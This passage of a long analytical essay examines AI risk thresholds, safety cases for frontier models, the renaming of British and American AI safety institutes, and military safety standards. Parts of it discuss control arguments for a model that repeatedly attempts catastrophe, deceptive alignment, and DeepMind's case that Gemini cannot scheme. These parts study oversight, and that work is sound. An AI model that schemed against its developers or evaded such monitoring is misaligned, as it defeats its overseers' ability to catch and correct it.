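Khlaaf and Myers West object to companies setting these limits at all. They base their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped develop commercial nuclear power. Starr distinguished measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Experts can investigate what might cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. But whether people should have to live with that risk depends on what they value, so experts have no special authority to decide it. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ended with measuring the risk, and that letting experts also decide whether to accept it was a sign of autocracy.

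AI laboratories decide for themselves how much risk from their own systems is acceptable. Anthropic's policy gives its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The people exposed to the risk have no vote in either decision.

Starr did propose limits himself. Besides his upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, he suggested a far lower target for designers of nuclear plants. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the lower target in two forms that do not agree. They give it as 10⁻⁸ deaths per person a year and as 0.1 deaths per million people a year, but

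10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 0.01.

The same passage describes the target as about one-hundredth of the minimum risk from natural hazards. If natural hazards kill roughly one person in a million each year, 10⁻⁸ is correct and the mistake is in the conversion.

Across eight billion people, an annual risk of death of 10⁻⁸ per person allows an average of 80 deaths a year, a risk of 0.1 per million allows 800, and Starr's upper limit would allow 800,000. A limit that seems strict for the neighbours of a power station could be intolerable for a model that affects the whole world, so AI laboratories can't simply copy the nuclear figures into their frameworks.

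The history is also more complicated than the argument suggests. Starr, who recommended the numbers, was an engineer with a career in the industry. Experts and companies can reasonably propose limits, as long as somebody else can reject them. The AI frameworks don't give anyone else that power, so Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint still stands despite this objection.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about which risks deserve weight. They describe two ways of valuing harm. One treats a single person disabled for a year as worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. The other adds up the expected harm. They associate the second with autocratic governments and armies, and think American AI policy is moving towards it. But looking only at each person's risk can hide the risk of a catastrophe. If AI had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would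 be a tenth of Starr's upper limit, and most people would still want to prevent it. Engineers also consider the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say that democracies use both measures.

They also reject the idea that AI is safe enough once it does better than the average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. In the hospital, an AI assistant might make fewer mistakes than junior doctors, but of kinds that the pharmacist has never learned to look for.

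### Marginal risk

A developer can also argue that its model's marginal risk is low, meaning that the model adds little to the existing danger. This argument is sometimes right, because withholding a model doesn't protect anyone if a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model.

A limit on how much risk each model may add to the current level can let the total keep growing, because each release raises that level. Suppose a rule lets developers release any model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than 10% above its current level. After n releases that each add the full 10%, the chance is 1.1ⁿ times its original level. It more than doubles after eight releases and is nearly 11 times as high after 25, although no developer has broken the rule. If the rule had always used the original level for comparison, it would have blocked the second release.

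Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk against their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. The French rule GAMAB also compares a new system with an existing one, but under it the baseline can improve but not get worse.

Some thresholds have a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic compares its models with a world where the best AI is from 2023. With a fixed baseline, a company cannot declare a model harmless just because last year's model was nearly as dangerous, but the baseline does not determine whether the company may release the model.

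At that stage, a laboratory can again compare itself with its competitors. In 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment. Anthropic allows itself to rely on marginal risk, but it must also report the total risk, explain how it compared itself with competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If a decision relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve the risk report. These conditions make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they do not limit the total risk.

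### What the developers reply

Developers can answer the demand for numbers by pointing out that they have no accident rates from which to calculate the risk, and that no authority has told them how much risk is acceptable.

The probability of an AI disaster is hard to estimate. Nobody can wait for disasters to happen and count them, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the speed of change. Nuclear engineers also had few meltdowns to count, but they could measure how often pumps, valves and other parts failed, and they combined those rates to estimate the chance of a meltdown. Nobody has comparable rates for how often people will try to make a weapon with a model's help, or how often a model will sabotage its owner's work.

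The second part is also true, and Khlaaf and Myers West agree that governments have not settled on a tolerable risk for AI. Companies therefore have to choose a limit themselves, but that does not explain why they keep it vague. A company that decides to release a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down. It could publish a rough figure, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its models contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people. The estimate behind it would be shaky, but outsiders could debate the figure and would notice if the company raised it the following year.

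### An outside review of Anthropic's judgement

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined one of Anthropic's risk assessments in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review in only two cases. The first is when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, but the company makes the decision.

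OpenAI has also begun to let outside organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first to do so. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the results.

Limited ability is a sound reason to call a model's risk low, but only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic accepts in its policy that the case for low risk may at first rest heavily on what a model cannot do, and it expects developers to add other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out that it had was becoming increasingly difficult to do with confidence and required more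 subjective assessments than it would like.

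## What became of the safety case when AI developers adopted it

When a developer says that a model poses little risk because its abilities are limited, outsiders can reasonably ask to see the argument. AI developers have begun to call such an argument a safety case, a term they took from safety engineers. The engineers already had a definition, standard notations and decades of practice, so it is easier to check what changed when AI developers adopted this term than when they adopted the word "safety".

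### The engineers' safety case

The first formal safety cases date from 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan's critique of how AI researchers use the term. In energy, chemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could follow the rules without thinking hard about what might go wrong in its own plant. A safety case requires the company to argue that its system is safe enough, and reviewers assume it isn't until the argument convinces them.

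Under the definition used by Britain's Ministry of Defence, a safety case's argument and evidence must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. One common notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, is named after its three parts.

For the hospital assistant, the top claim might be that the assistant's advice never causes a gentamicin overdose. The argument could be that every order passes through a simple program that blocks overdoses, so the claim holds if the program has the right limits and always uses the patient's latest kidney result. Each condition becomes a smaller claim. The evidence would be a pharmacist's check of the limits for the first, and a log of the kidney result used for each order for the second.

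Goal Structuring Notation works in much the same way, but uses the terms "goals" for claims, "strategies" for arguments and "solutions" for evidence. It also has symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Evidence from 2014 suggests that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

A good safety case also lists its defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, if the laboratory's computer failed, the blocking program might use yesterday's kidney result. The engineers could make the program refuse any order without a recent result. Otherwise, whoever is responsible for the risk would have to accept it openly.

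Engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and they keep it up to date until they retire the system. Before the hospital let the assistant handle a second drug, somebody would have to revise the case.

### How AI researchers took it up

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) explains how a developer could make a safety case for advanced AI. It defines a safety case more narrowly than engineers do, as a rationale for believing that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a fixed "deployment window". Its examples of a catastrophe are thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so such a case would not cover a wrong dose of gentamicin.

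They describe four kinds of argument, which they illustrate with a person who might steal a diamond. The person may be an infant who can't walk (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be someone who wouldn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security service may say that the diamond is secure (deference). For AI, deference means accepting the judgment of another AI system that people have reason to trust. They expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models became more powerful.

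Some of this reasoning is quantitative. Suppose a model keeps trying to cause a catastrophe, and the developer will shut everything down as soon as it catches one attempt. If each attempt has a probability *s* of succeeding and *c* of being caught, and the attempts are independent, the chance that a success comes first is

*s* ÷ (*s* + *c*).

If 1% of a model's attempts succeed and the developer catches 9%, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is one in ten. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit on the risk of catastrophe. To meet that limit with a model that was certain to keep trying, the developer would have to catch 999 attempts for every one that succeeded. Clymer and colleagues add that attempts are not really independent, because a model that fails without being caught may learn something about the controls.

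Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, stayed closer to the engineers' definition. In October 2024 they described a safety case as having four parts: a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% would be 10,000 times as high if their deployment window lasted a year. Both figures are only illustrations, but the difference shows how much the acceptable risk depends on who sets it.

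The idea spread quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has since helped write several templates and sketches. The International AI Safety Report cites Clymer and Buhl for its definition of a safety case.

Companies then put the term in their policies. Google DeepMind (2025) defines a safety case as an assessable argument that the severe risks from a model's most dangerous abilities have been "minimised to an acceptable level". A company governance body reviews the case, and the model goes on general release only if that body approves. DeepMind extended these reviews in September 2025 to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain thresholds, according to the trade news site SiliconANGLE (2025).

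Anthropic's policy required something similar, called an "affirmative case," once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In it, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model with the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. Two weeks after restating this requirement in February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and introduced Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models. Williams and Freund welcome the reports as more transparent but point out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

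### An argument that a model cannot help hackers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute, shows in detail what an inability argument looks like. Its top claim is that releasing a model would pose no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, and it breaks this down into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test.

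The safety case first divides cyberattacks into conventional and new kinds. For the conventional kinds, the developer lists ways the model might help an attacker, specifying the type of attacker, the method and the target for each. For example, the model might help a person with technical skills but no security training attack critical national infrastructure. The developer doesn't have to test every possibility, but it must include the easiest ones. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones either.

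Testing a model on a real power station would be dangerous, so the developer uses safe substitutes called proxy tasks. Here they are flag-finding exercises like the ones OpenAI gave Astra, some of which involve discovering weaknesses and some exploiting them.

| Claim | Support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has chosen the right threats to test | Risk research by outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
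| The exercises are a fair stand-in for real attacks | Experiments with people, and expert opinion | Evaluators may prefer exercises that the model does badly |
| The model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a security apprentice | Its scores on the exercises | The scores may not capture everything that matters in a real attack |
| The testers got the best out of the model | Tools, extra training and independent review | A hostile state may have better training data |
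| The model poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of attack | Monitoring, a plan to revise the case and an emergency plan | Harm may come faster than the developer can react |

The third claim can hold even when the model gives non-experts substantial help. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 10% of the exercises, and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts with the model solve 25%, the claim holds, although the model has made them two and a half times as successful. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template doesn't yet cover models that make attacks larger or more frequent without making attackers more skilled.

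An inability argument also stops working once a model has the ability it was said to lack. No developer could make such an argument for GPT-6 Astra, given how well it can hack. Clymer and colleagues had already expected any model that could do half of a large economy's mental work to have some of the abilities that inability arguments must rule out.

### A claim with no argument beneath it

Feakins and colleagues object to how the template handles new kinds of attack. The claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of such attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. In a safety case, the argument explains why the evidence is enough.

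All three pieces of evidence concern what the developer will do after a new kind of attack appears, not what the model can do. To support the claim with this evidence, the developer would have to argue something like "we will notice any new kind of attack and stop it before it does unacceptable harm". Anyone who read that would want to know how fast the developer could react. Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater that harm could outpace the response, but they leave it unanswered and say that a full safety case would have to address it.

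### Safe by design, or no trouble seen so far

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In their view, most argue at release that a finished model is safe because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Engineers instead argue from the decisions they made throughout the design. An airliner is safe to fly because its engineers reduced the chance of an accident at every stage, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence.

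For an AI model, such decisions might include removing weapons research from the training data or rejecting a new design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also criticise researchers at the British institute for suggesting separate safety cases for stages such as initial training, because a choice at one stage affects the risks at the next.

They add that AI researchers who use the term "safety case" must also use the methods that go with it. Clymer and Buhl both justify safety cases for AI partly on the grounds that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. Those industries' experience is no reason to trust an AI safety case that leaves out their methods.

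I would accept the point about names more readily than the comparison with aircraft. — 

Aircraft engineers can often calculate what a design change will do before building it. But an AI developer that removes weapons research from the training data still has to test the finished model to find out what weapons information it can still produce. Evidence from the design stage can therefore support tests at release, but it can't yet replace them.

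### Does their own case do better?

Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this are two "hazardous events": deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument sets goals for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each goal has its own evidence.

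This has one important advantage over the hacking template, because a developer who had done nothing during training would have an obvious gap in the diagram that a reviewer could ask about.

The sketch has other weaknesses. By its own account, it covers only two of many possible hazardous events, so it couldn't establish the top goal even if all its evidence were perfect. That evidence comes from published research rather than from one particular system, and showing that a technique can work doesn't show that it worked in the model under review. The sketch also defines a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, but an ability to help with weapons is not an event.

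Their example of leftover risk similarly never states how much risk of helping with weapons remains, which is what the person responsible for the risk most needs to know. In the example, the developer can't remove all the dangerous information from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse and then adds a further kind of safety training. The person responsible may then accept that the refusal training has made the model more inclined to flatter its users, but flattery is a side effect of that training.

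### Engineers review a real case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tests a completed argument, which is more informative than either sketch. It examines the safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model with the wrong goals could cause severe harm inside the company only if it could both understand its own situation and hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked both abilities.

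The six reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or described the system. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees. They judged the tests moderately good evidence that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

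The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great skill at hiding. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had hidden the fault. The crash was an accident, but it shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, and a hostile model might need only one. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss was less than half of the $1 billion they set as the threshold for severe financial harm.

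Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini or had written it only as research. If it was only research, many of the gaps are easier to excuse.

### A safety case cannot set its own target

Khlaaf and Myers West object to the phrase "a robustness target set based on a safety case" in DeepMind's framework. In engineering, somebody sets the target first, and engineers then write the safety case to argue that the system meets it. The chemical reactor's limit of 1 failure in 2,000 demands, for example, came from the number of bursts that the company and its regulator would tolerate. If the engineers could choose the target while writing the case, they could pass a device that failed 1 time in 200 by setting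 the target at 1 in 100.

DeepMind may have meant, more reasonably, that how reliable each part must be depends on how people will use the system. Engineers do work out reliability this way, as they did for the reactor, but they have to start from a tolerable level of risk, and DeepMind's Gemini case did not give one. The company has written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society does, DeepMind must at least say which harms its case covers.

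The objection applies less to the researchers' own papers. Goemans and colleagues assume somebody else has already decided how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues say regulators typically set the objectives, and reviewers should examine any that a developer chooses for itself.

### "Paper safety"

AI researchers can fairly reply that they never claimed their work was finished. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a foundational step and say that justifying the safety of AI is "far from a settled science". Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept that does not guarantee safety. This is a good defence of the papers, but not of a company that makes a safety case a condition of release, because the company is relying on a method that is still being developed.

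Some of the papers also cover the period after release. Buhl and colleagues call the safety case a living document and recommend starting it during design. After release, they want developers to check whether refusals work as often as the case assumed, and to update the case when someone finds a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking the case and to withdraw approval if it stops holding. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this work but think it lacks detail.

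Engineers have had trouble with safety cases too. After reviewing the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would concentrate on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. Most practitioners think safety cases work, and AI researchers have borrowed the method, but Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for it.

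Clymer and colleagues wanted outside experts to write a risk case alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. But a very similar practice was useful to Barrett's team, which included experienced assurance engineers. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe, and wrote three "counter-cases" against DeepMind's argument.

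In the Gemini safety case, DeepMind listed several defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong, and called them important. But it didn't estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. This suggests that Khlaaf and Myers West are wrong to think defeaters already solve the problem of developers looking only for support for their claims.

Outside review can expose such gaps, but Barrett's team took three months, working about one day a week. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking. A three-month review that began that day would have ended after OpenAI had released the next version. Reviewers could keep up more easily if they started while the developer was still building the model, which is when engineers would have started the safety case.

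## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

Governments also review AI models. Britain and the United States each created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Both governments have since removed "safety" from their institute's name.

### Britain chooses "security"

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would set up a criminal misuse team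 to work with the Home Office, and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess risks.

The government also presented the change as good for growth, reasoning that people will use AI more if they have confidence in it. On the same day, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how Claude could help in public services. Anthropic also works with the institute on evaluating AI models, so the government was forming a partnership with a company whose products it tests.

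Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in the ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change also met public expectations of such a body. He added that his department addressed bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI.

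His history is only partly right. Meyer (2025) notes in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute's original aims included tackling weapons and the possible loss of human control. But its earlier description of its work also included bias, so bias had been part of the staff's job, even if it never took up much of their time.

### The United States changes the name twice

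American policy had referred to both safety and security from the start. The first of eight principles in President Biden's 2023 executive order was that AI "must be safe and secure". In March 2024, the American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke of reducing the risks from models and of watermarking content so that people could tell synthetic material from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

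On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he also promised that the center would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". He evidently objected to how the previous government had used national security, not to the idea itself. He said that standards would no longer limit innovators, but it is unclear which standards he meant, since OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work with the institute.

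By November 2026 the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second change came from President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" and had nothing to do with safety. The Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* reported that he called for a new name for AI at a summit in 2025. On 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), agencies under the order "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the official reason, that today's systems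 "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence.

Developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Trump's executive order instead applies the term to everything that American law already counts as AI. That includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that existing laws and contracts keep their wording, but that problems could follow if federal terms diverge from those in industry standards and state laws. An engineer working to an ISO standard on "artificial intelligence" might then have to explain to a federal buyer that it covers the same thing. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition,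 according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some members of Congress prefer another name. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft from June, would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by law, with $20 million a year and no power to regulate. The draft does not contain the word "safety". "Security" may have been a late choice, because the entry for the table of contents still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

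The international network to which both bodies belong has also changed its name. According to Wikipedia's article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, ten countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security".

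### The mandates before and after

The British column below draws on Kyle's statements of February 2025. The American column draws on *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the center by its parent agency, NIST.

| Subject | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological risks | Stayed | Stayed |
| Testing models in cooperation with developers | Stayed | Stayed |
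| Harm that comes from the models themselves | Stayed | Not on the 2026 list |
| Bias and wider social harm | Gone; other programmes deal with bias | Not on the 2026 list |
| Watermarks on AI-made content | Not mentioned | Gone |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team | Not on the 2026 list |
| Foreign models | Tests models from any country | Looks for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' models |
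| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Opposes "burdensome and unnecessary" rules abroad |

The American mandate changed more than the British one. CAISI is supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that could exclude a disaster nobody has yet seen, though the mandate's examples of such risks are not a complete list. CAISI also has to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. That goal can conflict with its testing, because finding that an American model was dangerous would strengthen the case for the foreign rules it is supposed to oppose.

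### Accidents and adversaries

Engineers class accidents as safety problems and malicious acts as security problems. The hospital has a safety problem if its assistant proposes a wrong dose because it is reading last night's blood results, and a security problem if someone alters the results to give a patient a fatal dose. The two problems need different defences, because an attacker will look for whatever the defences miss.

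The two aims can also conflict. Suppose the login system on a ward's drug cabinet fails. For safety, the cabinet should open so that a nurse can treat a patient in an emergency. For security, it should stay locked so that nobody can steal the morphine.

"Security" fits most of the British institute's work better than "safety" did by the engineers' test, because the work concerns harm that terrorists, hackers and fraudsters intend. Kyle's new name is therefore closer to the engineers' usage than to the laboratories'. The institute also differed from a railway safety authority, since it mainly tested models and did not approve systems for a stated use.

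But "security" is ambiguous too. The House draft uses it partly to mean protecting AI systems from attack, and lists tampering, prompt injection and model extraction among the threats. CAISSI's mandate also covers national security, which means protecting the country. A model can be secure in one sense but not the other. For example, a developer could prevent anyone from stealing a model, but an authorised user could still get its help with a weapon.

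"Security" is also a poor word for accidents. Kyle kept them in the institute's remit, warning Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. The word can cover these risks if the model is treated as the adversary, which makes sense for a model that schemes against its developers but not for one that deletes the wrong files by mistake.

### Whether the work changed

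Under its new name, the British institute has continued to help develop safety cases and to study accidents. An engineer could reasonably count the 19 events it found in its July 2026 hacking tests as safety failures, because the testers had not meant the models to go beyond the test. On this evidence, Kyle's promise that the work would not change holds up fairly well for research on the most capable models.

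CAISI recently published a post about cheating on evaluations of AI agents, a subject the old institute could easily have taken up. It also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with weights anyone can download. The assessment fits CAISI's newer task of comparing American systems with those of adversaries.

Publications are an incomplete guide, though, because they include only the work that staff finished. If the British institute abandoned a study of bias in February 2025, no publication would show it. Comparing how many people worked on each subject before and after the change would be better evidence.

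Some observers welcomed the continuity. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the first American change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Ian Hogarth, chair of the British institute, said it had focused on security from the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* deals more with capacity than with names. It proposes a much larger American center with high-security computing, because the government cannot yet respond to the most extreme risks.

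The British renaming drew criticism. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* interpreted the change as a hint that Britain would pursue growth without much regulation. It also wrongly reported that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI", when Kyle had kept several of the most serious ones. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf works, focused on the partnership with the defence laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described a turn towards using the most advanced models in defence, and warned that weaknesses in those models could themselves threaten national security.

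A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* accepted that governments must deal with national security but was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He also mentioned AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

Those who want the broader meaning of "safety" will agree with him, but he also has a case on bias under the engineers' narrower meaning. An assistant that regularly proposed the wrong dose for patients of one ethnic group would be biased and would also injure people. A rule against focusing on bias could lead testers to neglect a hazard that safety engineers would want them to find. Kyle's answer, that other programmes deal with bias, is adequate only if those programmes can examine the models as closely as the institute can.

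### "Safety" in the White House commitments

The Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name but still uses the word to describe what it wants from companies. On the day of the "Super Intelligence" order, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general, so the commitments also cover AI that is not smarter than people.

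Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
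- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

In December 2026 the White House announced that the companies would hire auditors to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company must also form its internal team by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), but faces no penalty for missing the date.

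The commitments use "safety" in the laboratories' sense. They concern what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and they cover the same cyber, biological and chemical risks as CAISI's mandate. The administration therefore calls those risks matters of national security when its own center tests for them, and matters of safety when a company does. The clause about unintended access, which followed the break-ins during tests, comes closest to the engineers' meaning because it is meant to prevent a particular kind of accident.

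Engineers in other dangerous industries would recognise internal checks, outside audits and reports to the board. But an auditor who confirms that a company's controls work has not shown that they are the right controls, just as the Mars lander's software worked as specified and still destroyed the craft. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, whereas an independent assessor's report on a European railway has legal force.

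The timetable is also awkward because the companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, but the standards for the controls those auditors will check are not due until January.

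## Safety claims for AI in military use

Four of the six companies that signed the White House accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) had made contracts with the American military in July 2025. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had its own definition of safety long before it bought any chatbots, and its engineers have to apply that definition to weapons.

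### What safety means for a weapon

American military engineers work to MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), which defines safety as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. The standard defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* death, injury or damage, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to such an unplanned event. Without these two definitions, every working missile would count as unsafe. With them, a missile causes a mishap if it explodes in its own launcher, but not if it sinks an enemy ship. A 2012 briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, explains that "unplanned" was deliberately added to the definition of a hazard.

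The definition is harder to apply to the choice of target. Suppose a crew fires at what they believe is an ammunition store, but it is a clinic. The missile worked, the crew followed orders, and nobody intended to kill the patients. The standard's wording seems to cover the patients' deaths, because they were unintentional and engineers must consider effects on the public. If a commander instead expected three bystanders to die and fired anyway, those deaths were part of the plan, and whether they were justified is a question for the law of war.

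Engineers grade each hazard by how bad the resulting mishap could be and how likely it is:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

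A mishap is catastrophic if it causes a single death or a loss of $10 million. A hazard that could kill someone can never be graded "Low", however unlikely the death is, and it leaves the table only if it is eliminated. But a mishap that kills one person falls in the same column as one that kills a thousand.

"Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million. By the arithmetic used for the reactor, engineers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show a probability that low with 95% confidence.

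The standard treats a risk as acceptable if the responsible official is willing to accept it without further precautions, and it sets no fixed limit. Engineers reduce risk within the limits of cost, time and the needs of the mission. For a serious or high risk, a representative of the users must also agree. That representative comes from a military command or agency, so the people who live near the target are not represented.

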